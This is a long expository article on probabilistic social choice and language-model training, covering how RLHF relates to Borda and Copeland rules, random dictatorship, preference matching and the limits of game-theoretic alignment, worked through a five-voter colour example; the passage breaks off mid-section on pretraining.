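# Probabilistic social choice and the output distributions of language models

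## How a model's output distribution can be read as a vote

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Multiplying those probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. The text that a user supplies is the *prompt*, and one complete output is a *response*. For a fixed prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over responses. People who train models call this distribution the *policy* and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$ for response $y$ and prompt $x$, or $\pi(y)$ when the prompt stays fixed. Each time somebody submits the prompt, the software draws one response from the distribution, so the same prompt can get different responses.

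A newly trained model imitates its training text, which includes much that nobody wants from an assistant, so developers adjust the policy using human judgments. They show people (*annotators*) two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person picks, and train the model towards the picks. Annotators mostly agree about arithmetic but often disagree about politics, humour, or how bluntly to answer a medical question, and training still produces a single policy.

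Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's conflicting preferences into one decision. Most of it concerns rules that pick a winner, but a smaller branch, probabilistic social choice, studies rules that give each candidate a chance of winning. These rules produce a probability distribution over candidates, which has the same mathematical form as a language model's policy. Theorems about randomized voting are therefore relevant to language models, though how relevant depends on details of training that the election analogy tends to obscure.

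### Rankings, shares and lotteries

Suppose that each person ranks a finite set of responses to one prompt from best to worst, without ties. The full list of rankings is the *profile*. A *lottery* is any probability distribution over the responses, so a model's policy for that prompt is a lottery. A *probabilistic social choice function* assigns a lottery to every possible profile. Ordinary elections are the special case in which one candidate gets all the probability.

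A voting rule can use chance to avoid favouritism. If two people face two options and want opposite ones, any rule that picks a winner without chance has to favour one of the people or one of the options, while a fair coin toss treats both people and both options equally.

Preference data usually contain less information than a profile. The *pairwise share* $P(y \succ y')$ is the fraction of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$, which is also the probability that a randomly drawn person picks $y$ from the pair. The *margin* is $P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y)$, so a 60–40 split gives a margin of 0.2.

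Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use a small example that is worth learning by heart. Five people name their favourite colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue (R ≻ G ≻ B). The other three rank blue first, then red, then green (B ≻ R ≻ G). The pairwise shares follow by counting:

| | over R | over B | over G | Sum × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
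| R | – | 2/5 | 5/5 | 7 |
| B | 3/5 | – | 3/5 | 6 |
| G | 0/5 | 2/5 | – | 2 |

Everyone prefers red to green. Blue beats both red and green by three to two, which makes it a *Condorcet winner*, a response that a majority prefers to each other response. Blue is also the first choice of three of the five people. The last column gives the *Borda scores*, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the rule in the eighteenth century. With three responses, each ranking gives two points to the top response, one to the middle and none to the bottom. Red has the highest score. A response's points in one ranking equal the number of responses below it, so its Borda score is also the number of pairwise wins it has across all the rankings.

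### Why a trained policy is a voting rule of sorts

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that training a language model on human preferences implements a probabilistic social choice function. For a given prompt, the candidates are the finite set of responses up to some maximum length, and the annotators are the electorate. Training uses a dataset of the annotators' comparisons to produce a distribution over the candidates, so it maps preference profiles to lotteries. Aligning a model then means choosing a function with good properties and bringing the policy as close to it as training allows.

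This is right about an idealized training run, but a real policy also depends on which comparisons the developer collected, the model that training started from, and the random seed. Two runs with the same five hundred annotators will not give the same lottery. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner formulation that separates the profile, the pairwise shares it induces, and the policy that an algorithm computes from those shares. An algorithm *implements* a probabilistic social choice function if, for every profile, running it on the induced shares gives the lottery that the function prescribes. Under this definition, one can prove or refute the claim that RLHF is a voting rule.

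Some differences between elections and language models remain under every formulation. In an election, every candidate is on the ballot. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a language model's candidate responses are effectively unlimited and that annotators judge only a sparse sample of them, so the trained system must extrapolate to unseen responses and prompts, and from the annotators to everyone else. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, also list differences between the two settings before translating any voting axioms.

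Still, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues, every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers had voting in mind. The three-colour case involves neither sparse data nor extrapolation, so one can see which rule it is.

### RLHF in two steps

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It begins by fitting a *reward model*, which assigns each response a score $r(y)$. The usual assumption, the *Bradley–Terry model*, is that

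$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}} = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A response with a higher score wins more often, and responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. Developers choose the scores that make the annotators' observed choices most probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this model a useful approximation that often works well in practice. The natural interpretation is that each response has one true quality, which annotators perceive with noise. If two groups of annotators want different things, the formula still gives each response one score and treats their disagreement as noise.

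Then comes the policy. Reinforcement learning changes the model so that its responses earn a high expected reward, minus a penalty for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If training reaches the exact optimum, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward, so RLHF without the penalty elects that response.

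### The top score goes to the Borda winner

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the rewards fitted in RLHF rank responses by Borda score if the data are unlimited, the developer draws pairs uniformly at random, and each response can take any score independently of the others. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind the theorem to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on computing tournament results.

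The proof takes a few lines. With unlimited data, fitting the scores means minimizing

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq y'} P(y \succ y') \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big).$$

Differentiate with respect to the score of one response $y$, using $P(z \succ y) = 1 - P(y \succ z)$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = \sum_{z \neq y} \Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every $y$, so the win rates that the model predicts for $y$ must add up to the win rates that $y$ actually has. The actual ones add up to the Borda score (divided by the number of people). Now add $\tfrac12$ to both sides, for a tie of $y$ with itself:

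$$f\big(r(y)\big) = \text{Borda}(y) + \tfrac12, \qquad f(t) = \sum_{z} \sigma\big(t - r(z)\big).$$

The sum in $f$ runs over all responses, so $f$ is the same function for every $y$, and it strictly increases in $t$. Ranking responses by Borda score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by reward. If some response wins every comparison unanimously, no finite minimum exists, because raising its score always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on squared scores, which doesn't change the ranking.

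Maximizing reward without a KL penalty thus puts all probability on the Borda winner (ties aside). In the five-person example that is red.

In the example, solving the equations with green's score set to 0 gives red a score of about 1.55 and blue about 1.24. These scores predict that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. The fit still matches each response's total win rate, as it must. Red's predicted win rates of 0.82 over green and 0.58 over blue sum to 1.4, as do its true rates of 1 and 0.4. But each response has only one score, so red's unanimous victory over green raises the score used in all its comparisons, including the one with blue, which a majority prefers to red.

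Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2b, a small open language model from Google. They drew 2048 synthetic comparisons from the five-person population, each time picking two colours uniformly and a person at random. They fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained the policy with the KL penalty set to zero. The trained policy chose red with probability close to 1. This is good evidence that the theorem holds in real training code. It provides no evidence about deployed assistants, because their answers are longer than a colour word and their developers leave the penalty on.

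The penalty makes the output distribution less concentrated on the winner but doesn't change the underlying voting rule. With a reference model that gives the three colours equal chances, $\beta = 1$ yields about 51% red, 38% blue and 11% green, while $\beta = 0.1$ yields 95% red. If the reference model instead says "blue" twice as often as "red", blue stays ahead at $\beta = 1$. Halpern and colleagues state that, in general, the higher a response's Borda score, the larger the factor by which training multiplies its reference probability. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that a penalized policy is a compromise between the reward winner and an unaligned pretrained model. That seems a fair objection, at least to the claim that the penalty fixes a bad voting rule.

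Nobody ranks red last, while two people out of five rank blue last, so some people would call red the sensible compromise. Borda favors broadly acceptable responses. The example shows only that RLHF, in the idealized setting, can pass over a response that most people rank first, and that it does so by a rule its users never chose.

### Where the theorem stops

Each assumption of the theorem carries weight, and relaxing them changes the winner.

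In practice, the pairs that annotators compare are not uniform, because the responses come from a model that produces some more often than others. The theorem then holds with a weighted Borda score, which is the probability of beating a response drawn from the distribution that supplied the candidates. In the five-person example, if green comes up with probability $g$ in each draw, red's weighted score minus blue's is $0.5g - 0.1$. Red therefore wins if green makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and blue wins if it makes up less. The result depends on how often the developer shows people green, which none of them likes best, even though their opinions stay the same. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also names this sensitivity to the particular comparisons in the dataset as a key limitation of RLHF.

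Many developers collect several judgments for each pair of responses and keep only the majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, this preprocessing replaces Borda with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. Blue wins two contests, red wins one, and green wins none, so RLHF outputs blue.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, go further and argue that under mild assumptions RLHF does respect majorities and Condorcet winners, which would help explain why it works so well in practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) identifies the assumption as one annotator per comparison. With a single label per pair, every recorded share is 0 or 1, so a response that wins all its recorded comparisons has the highest Borda score. But the majority is then a majority of the recorded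 labels, which may differ from the majority of people. Suppose a developer asks one randomly drawn person about each of the three colour pairs. Red wins both its comparisons with probability 0.4 and blue wins both with probability 0.36, even though three of the five people put blue first. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three colours tie.

Free scores are the least realistic assumption. A real reward model is one neural network that scores every response, so raising one score moves others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, where each response is a list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. This corresponds to freezing a language model's internal representation and training only a final layer on top. In this setting, Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad family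 of similar methods with convex losses can violate unanimity, ranking one response above another that everyone prefers. This can happen because the weights have to fit all comparisons at once, and the two responses may differ only along a direction that has little effect on the overall fit. Borda with free scores never violates unanimity. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes another way to fit linear rewards that reduces, but does not eliminate, violations of unanimity and majority agreement compared with Bradley–Terry.

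So "RLHF implements Borda" is a precise statement about one idealized procedure, and a decent first guess about the rest.

### What one might ask of a lottery

Social choice theorists judge rules by *axioms*, properties that a rule either has for every profile or lacks. These are the ones that matter for policies:

- *Condorcet consistency*: if a Condorcet winner exists, it gets probability 1.
- The *Smith criterion*, for when there is none: probability goes only to the Smith set, the smallest set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it by majority.
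- *Ex post efficiency*: no probability goes to a response that everyone ranks below some other response (in the example, green).
- *Proportionality*: a response's probability is at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first, and ideally equals that share.
- *Strategyproofness*: no person can get a lottery they prefer by misreporting, where in the standard form a better lottery is one that gives at least as much probability to the person's top response, to their top two, and so on down the ranking.
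- *Monotonicity*: moving a response up in somebody's ranking never lowers its probability.
- *Clone consistency*: adding a paraphrase that everyone ranks right next to the original leaves the probabilities of all other responses alone.
- *Composition consistency*, which is stronger: the probability within a group of clones also divides as it would if the clones were the only options.
- *Population consistency*: if two separate groups of people would each get the same lottery, the two groups together get it too.
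- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective choice between two responses depends only on how people rank those two.
- Low *distortion*, a matter of degree: average satisfaction under the lottery never falls far short of the best achievable, whatever the strengths of feeling behind the data.

Each of the well-known rules lacks some desirable property. For instance, *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) shows that random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and outputs their first choice, is strategyproof but can give a majority's first choice a probability below 1. It also shows that maximal lotteries, which no other lottery beats in expected margin, are Condorcet-consistent but can sometimes be manipulated.

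### Full rankings and pairwise shares

The available information limits which voting rules can be applied. Some rules need the whole profile. Others, called *C2 rules* in Peter Fishburn's classification, need only the pairwise shares. Borda is a C2 rule because its scores are sums of pairwise shares, and maximal lotteries are C2 because they depend only on margins. *C1 rules*, such as Copeland, need even less information, since they depend only on which side has the majority in each pair.

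The five-person example doesn't show this distinction, because its shares happen to determine the profile. Everyone prefers red to green, which leaves three possible rankings. Three people prefer blue to red, and they must hold B ≻ R ≻ G, the only one of the three rankings that puts blue above red. Only these same three people prefer blue to green, so nobody holds R ≻ B ≻ G, and the other two must hold R ≻ G ≻ B.

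Pairwise shares usually do not determine how many people rank each option first. For example, one group might have two people with the rankings R ≻ B ≻ G and G ≻ B ≻ R, and another might have two people with B ≻ R ≻ G and G ≻ R ≻ B. Every pairwise share is one half in both groups, but red is one person's first choice in the first group and nobody's in the second. Random dictatorship therefore gives red half the probability in the first group and none in the second. An algorithm that uses only pairwise shares must return the same policy for both groups, so Kim and colleagues conclude that no such algorithm can implement random dictatorship.

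The restriction applies to most preference learning as developers now practise it. Halpern and colleagues note that even when annotators rank several responses at once, developers often split the rankings into separate pairs before training, which discards information about who ranked what first. More comparisons of the same kind can't recover that information, because even perfectly accurate pairwise shares fit both groups of two.

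## Random dictatorship and preference matching

If 60% of people want one answer and 40% want another, the most literal way for a model to represent them is to give the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. Random dictatorship is the voting rule that does this. The example of the two groups of two people shows that no algorithm can recover its output probabilities from pairwise shares for every profile. A training method called preference matching can still reach them for some profiles, under an assumption close to one that RLHF already makes.

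### Drawing one person

Random dictatorship picks one person uniformly at random and outputs that person's first choice, so the probability of each response equals the share of people who rank it first. In the five-person example, blue has probability 0.6, red has 0.4 and green has 0.

Random dictatorship can't select a response that everyone ranks below the same alternative, because nobody ranks that response first. This is why green gets no probability, and it makes the rule ex post efficient. *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023) argues for the same conclusion on the grounds that any change to the outcome would make the person drawn worse off.

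Condorcet consistency fails in the same example, since blue is the Condorcet winner but gets probability 0.6 instead of 1. Suppose instead that three people have different favourites and all rank the same fourth response second. The fourth response is the Condorcet winner because it beats each favourite by two to one, but random dictatorship never outputs it because nobody ranks it first.

A random dictatorship can give people unequal chances of being drawn. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) defines a version in which person $n$ is drawn with probability $\lambda_n$, and shows that the rule is strategyproof whatever the weights. (Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more candidates, no other rules are both strategyproof and ex post efficient.) The paper also shows that a single model can give each person the same welfare as the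 random dictatorship exactly when some model attains the average of everyone's ideal outcomes, weighted by $\lambda_n$. This is always possible for one prompt and an unrestricted policy, because a mixture of responses is itself a lottery, so sampling from the policy can replace drawing a person. A real network has to handle all prompts with one set of parameters, so it may not be able to attain the average.

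### The preference matching policy

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a case where 51% of annotators prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. An accurate reward model gives the first response a slightly higher score, so a policy that maximizes reward always produces it. They illustrate the problem with a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain's decision might depend on whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80, but a model that always names the more popular dish doesn't show how they split.

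They define the *preference matching policy* for a reward $r$ as

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{z} e^{r(z)}}.$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a 51–49 split in the reward model becomes a 51–49 split in the output. Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. It is undesirable for arithmetic, where the model would give wrong answers as often as its annotators do.

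To train such a policy, they add a term $R$ to the reward that depends on the response's own probability, and work out what $R$ has to be. Write $\pi_i$ and $r_i$ for the probability and reward of response $i$. The problem is to maximize

$$\sum_i \pi_i\big(r_i + R(\pi_i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_i = 1.$$

With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, the optimum satisfies

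$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) + \lambda = 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

If the optimum is the matching policy, then $r_i$ equals $\log \pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

$$R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = -\log \pi_i + c.$$

The constant $c$ is the same for all responses to the prompt. With three or more responses, any two probabilities that sum to less than one can occur side by side, so $c$ can't vary with $\pi$ either, and the equation has to hold as an identity in $\pi$. Its left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating and dividing by $\pi$ yields

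$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

Neither constant affects training. $C_1$ adds the same amount to every policy's objective, and so does $C_2/\pi$, whose average over $k$ responses is always $kC_2$. What remains is $-\log \pi$, whose average under the policy is its Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Preference matching therefore maximizes expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly one on the entropy:

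$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y) - \log \pi(y)\big].$$

Conversely, this objective equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a constant, so the matching policy is its only maximum.

### Why the KL penalty doesn't do the same

The penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in standard RLHF already rewards entropy with weight $\beta$, but it also pulls the policy towards responses that are likely under the reference model. Preference matching keeps only the entropy term, with weight one. This is equivalent to standard RLHF with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that assigns every response equal probability, though nobody has such a model for real text.

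The reference model can pull the trained policy far from the reward model's preferences. With $\beta = 1$ and two responses, the trained policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the reward model's odds. Suppose the reward model prefers the second response by 70 to 30, but the reference model produces the first one 99 times as often. The trained policy then picks the first response about 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this *preference collapse*. They sampled pairs of responses from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model's relative probability for a pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's was much more spread out. They suspect that response length is the cause, because a response's probability shrinks roughly exponentially with its number of *tokens*, the words and word fragments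 that a model produces one at a time. Replacing KL with another divergence from the same family doesn't help, because the reference model stays in the formula.

A $\beta$ below 1 also exaggerates majority preferences. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that with two possible outcomes, the RLHF policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}$, where $p(y)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$. If the reference model gives both outcomes equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, a 60–40 split among people becomes 98–2 in the output. The same formula holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Raising $\beta$ reduces the exaggeration, but *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that it also keeps the policy closer to the original model, which fits human preferences less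 well.

### The experiments

The pure matching objective fails on real text. Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with it and got a perplexity above 2,300, against about 7 for standard RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step. The output was not readable English. Llama-2-7B did better, with a perplexity of 7.15 against 5.48 for standard RLHF.

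The likely cause is the number of possible responses. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. The matching policy gives each string a weight of $e^{r}$. If a sensible answer scores 20 points above a gibberish string, its weight is about half a billion times larger, but still negligible next to the combined weight of all the gibberish. Reward models also learn from comparisons of readable text, so their scores for gibberish are unreliable.

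The repair, *conditional preference matching*, keeps the entropy term only for responses whose probability under the reference model is at least a threshold $\alpha$, and uses the ordinary KL term for all others. Among responses that meet the threshold, the optimal policy is still proportional to $e^{r}$.

The theorem is neat, but it is hard to reconcile with the experiments' thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At most ten responses can each have a probability of 0.1 or more, and for answers of a hundred tokens there will usually be none. RLHF code computes these probabilities one token at a time, so presumably the threshold acted on tokens. In that case, the theorem doesn't describe the training, because it is about whole responses.

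Xiao and colleagues used a public dataset of annotators' choices between assistant replies, with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases. They used a fifth of the data for initial fine-tuning, two fifths for the reward model and two fifths for reinforcement learning. To score a trained model, they generated two responses to each test prompt and computed the relative probabilities the model gave them. They then calculated the KL divergence between these probabilities and the reward model's, and averaged it over prompts, so a score of zero means a perfect match. The table gives the scores for standard RLHF and for the best of the three thresholds.

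| Model | β | Standard RLHF | Conditional matching | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 26% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 19% |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |

Conditional matching beat standard RLHF in all eighteen combinations of model, $\beta$ and threshold, but the improvement is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports an improvement of 29% to 41% "in alignment with human preferences", using the most favourable $\beta$ for each model. At $\beta = 1$, the value the theory calls for, OPT-1.3B improved by 24%. Alignment was also measured against the reward model used to train the policy, and no human judged the results.

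After conditional matching, the models are also still far from sampling in proportion to the reward model's preferences. A policy that always picked the same one of two responses when the reward model was indifferent between them would score $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Llama-2-7B averaged between 1.33 and 1.57 at the best thresholds.

On Llama-2-7B with $\beta = 1$ and a threshold of 0.3, the method also increased the average response length from 108 tokens to 254 and raised perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64. Entropy fell in every setting, even though the method rewards it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on responses above it. The reported entropies are too small to be totals for responses of that length, so they are probably averages per token, and the longer responses may still have higher total entropy.

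Later papers have adopted the diagnosis but looked for other remedies. *Diverse Preference Learning* proposes an algorithm called SPL and argues that diversity also helps models solve problems. If a geometry problem needs coordinates and the model nearly always tries a synthetic proof, repeated attempts won't solve it, but a more varied model will eventually succeed. Whether preference matching works at the scale of current assistants is an open question. Xiao and colleagues expected it to do better on larger models, but they based that guess on two small ones.

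### When matching is a random dictatorship

The rewards come from comparisons of two responses, but the matching policy uses them to choose among all responses at once. A classical model of individual choice connects $e^{r}$ to first choices.

Suppose that person $i$ gives response $y$ the personal score

$$u_i(y) = r(y) + \varepsilon_i(y)$$

and ranks the responses by these scores. The reward $r(y)$ is common to everyone. The terms $\varepsilon_i(y)$ are independent across people and responses, and each follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with cumulative distribution $F(t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$ and density $f(t) = e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$.

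What fraction of people rank $y$ first? For a person whose score for $y$ is $t$, every other response $z$ must score below $t$, which happens with probability $F(t - r(z))$. So the fraction is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f\big(t - r(y)\big) \prod_{z \neq y} F\big(t - r(z)\big)\, dt.$$

Each factor contributes an exponential, and the exponents add up. With $S = \sum_z e^{r(z)}$, where the sum now includes $y$, the integral becomes

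$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{r(y)}\, e^{-t} \exp\big(-S e^{-t}\big)\, dt.$$

Substituting $s = e^{-t}$ turns this into

$$\int_0^\infty e^{r(y)}\, e^{-S s}\, ds = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{S}.$$

This is the matching policy. With only two responses, the same calculation gives the Bradley–Terry formula, so unlimited comparisons recover $r$ up to an added constant, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. In a large population of this kind, fitting rewards to pairwise comparisons and sampling in proportion to $e^{r}$ therefore gives each response its first-choice share. The resulting policy is a random dictatorship, even though no one was asked for a first choice. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for pairwise data, because the Gumbel assumption rules out most profiles.

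### Whose noise is it?

The proof treats $\varepsilon_i(y)$ as a lasting difference between people, such as one person liking blunt answers more than the average person does. The same comparisons are equally consistent with everyone having the same preferences and sometimes making mistakes. Suppose that every annotator, on reflection, prefers answer A to answer B but picks B 40% of the time because the two are hard to tell apart. Matching then outputs B 40% of the time, while a random dictatorship over people's considered rankings would always output A.

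The usual dataset can't show whether a split in the answers comes from disagreement between annotators or from each annotator answering inconsistently, since each annotator sees a given pair at most once. Asking the same annotators about the same pair twice would help. If their second answers agree with their first, the split is between annotators.

Sometimes the difference is harmless. *Diverse Preference Learning* gives the example of two synonyms between which people have no strong preference. RLHF would produce one of them nearly all of the time, but the variation is worth keeping whatever its source. For a medical dosage, output that reproduces annotators' mistakes is a defect. Xiao and colleagues' restriction to questions of opinion matters because it excludes such cases, but somebody has to decide which questions are matters of opinion.

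Real populations presumably have both kinds of variation. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) models this case by giving each person their own scores $u$ and adding noise to each person's ranking. The probability that random dictatorship gives to $y$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{e^{s\,u(y)}}{\sum_z e^{s\,u(z)}}\right],$$

where the average runs over people and $s$ controls how closely their rankings follow their scores. This is an average of many matching policies, one per person. A single reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons produces one matching policy for the whole population, and in general the two don't agree. As $s$ grows, the noise disappears and each person contributes only their true first choice. The five-person example is of this type, with two kinds of people and no noise at all.

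### The fitted rewards of the five people

For the five people, whose Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, the matching policy is the same lottery as RLHF with $\beta = 1$ and an even-handed reference model:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Preference matching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

The two lotteries give the highest probability to different colours, and the matching policy outputs green about one time in nine. All five people would prefer a lottery that moved green's probability to red, so the matching policy is not ex post efficient.

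This happens because the Gumbel model, with these scores, describes a different population, even though the pairwise shares are exact and the fit is the best available. The model predicts that 18% of people prefer green to red and that 11% rank green first. It also predicts that all six possible rankings occur, while the real group contains only two.

The efficiency failure occurs with any finite rewards, so it isn't caused by the five people's poor fit to the Bradley–Terry model. An exponential is never zero, so every response gets some probability, including any that everybody ranks below another response. Lowering green's score makes it rarer but doesn't remove it. The conditional version can remove responses, but it does so based on their probability under the reference model, regardless of whether people unanimously reject them.

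The two groups of two people give a second counterexample. All pairwise shares are one half, so all fitted rewards are equal and the matching policy gives each colour probability one third. In each group, two colours each have a first-choice share of one half and the third has none, so the matching policy doesn't match the first-choice shares of either group.

Preference matching equals random dictatorship when people's preferences differ from a common ranking in many small, independent ways. The two differ when people fall into camps, which is usually closer to how people disagree about politics or religion.

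### Why a game can't do the matching

Another family of methods trains through a game instead of a reward model. Two policies respond to the same prompt, the first with $y$ and the second with $y'$. The first tries to maximize the payoff $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$ against the worst possible opponent, where $\Psi$ is a function that the designer chooses. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is the case $\Psi(t) = t$. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove that no smooth $\Psi$ makes the matching policy the equilibrium, even though equilibria of games often mix several options in exact proportions, as in rock–paper–scissors.

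The natural choices of $\Psi$ fail to match preferences because they put all the probability on one response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward beats every other response by majority, so it is a Condorcet winner. Shi and colleagues show that the equilibrium puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner whenever $\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t > \tfrac12$ and $\Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t < \tfrac12$. NLHF and any increasing $\Psi$ satisfy this condition.

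Shi and colleagues' theorem also covers more unusual payoffs. Let $\pi^*$ be any target policy that gives positive probability to each of $n$ responses. The payoff must be a constant $C$ when the two competing policies produce the same response, and otherwise $f(\pi^*(y)/\pi^*(y'))$ for one smooth function $f$. Neither $C$ nor $f$ may depend on $n$ or on the target. These restrictions make the payoff learnable, because under Bradley–Terry a pairwise share determines the ratio of two target probabilities but not the probabilities themselves, which require a sum over every possible response. The theorem shows that no payoff of this form makes every target the unique equilibrium of its game.

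The proof begins with what uniqueness demands. At a unique equilibrium, the target policy must earn the same payoff against every response that the opponent could play. Otherwise the opponent would leave some response unused, and the first policy could change its mixture slightly without losing anything. Writing $\pi_j$ for the target probability of response $j$, this means that

$$C\pi_j + \sum_{i \neq j} \pi_i\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}\right)$$

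is the same number for every $j$. Since the condition must hold for all targets, it must survive moving a little probability between any two other responses. Taking the derivative along such a move restricts $f$ to the form

$$f(x) = a\log x + b + \frac{c}{x}.$$

If we substitute this back into the sum, the logarithm leaves a term $-a \log \pi_j$, which varies with $j$. No other term can cancel it, so $a = 0$. The remaining terms are constant only if $b = C + (n-1)c$. But $b$, $c$ and $C$ must stay the same for every $n$, so $c = 0$ and $b = C$. Then every outcome of the game has the same payoff, so every policy is an equilibrium and the equilibrium is not unique.

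Some payoffs work without the restrictions on their design. Shi and colleagues give one that pays $-\pi^*(y')/\pi^*(y)$ for different responses and $n - 1$ for equal ones. Computing it requires $n$, the number of possible responses, which is enormous and unknown. A second uses the raw target probabilities, but a developer who had those could sample from them directly, without the game.

The theorem doesn't settle what happens if $\Psi$ is continuous but not smooth, and it covers only games without a regularizer. Practical methods usually add one, and Shi and colleagues list the regularized case as an open problem. At least under Bradley–Terry, one solution to that case is easy to find. With $\Psi(t) = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$, the payoff of $y$ against $y'$ is $r(y) - r(y')$, so neither policy's best choice depends on the other's. If each policy's entropy is added to its objective, both solve the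 preference matching problem, and the equilibrium is the matching policy. The matching comes entirely from the entropy term, as it does without a game, and the result has every problem of fitted rewards.

### Is a pretrained model a random dictatorship?

Imitation is a more direct way to learn first choices than comparisons. Suppose that each person writes down their favourite response to a prompt and a developer trains the model to predict these texts. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_y q(y)\log\pi(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the share of people who wrote $y$. It is lowest when $\pi = q$, so the policy that minimises it equals the first-choice shares. This time the argument needs no reward model and no assumption about noise.

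Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, applies the same loss to an enormous collection of text. *Diverse Preference Optimization* describes the result as a distribution that matches the data. This can be compared to a random dictatorship in which each author's chance of being the dictator is proportional to how much text they contributed.

Half of the analogy is sound. Let $v_n$ be the amount of text by author $n$, and let $q_n$ describe how that author writes. A model that fits the data perfectly continues a prompt $x$ with $y$ with probability

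$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_n \lambda_n(x)\, q_n(y \mid x), \qquad \lambda_n(x) \propto v_n\, q_n(x).$$

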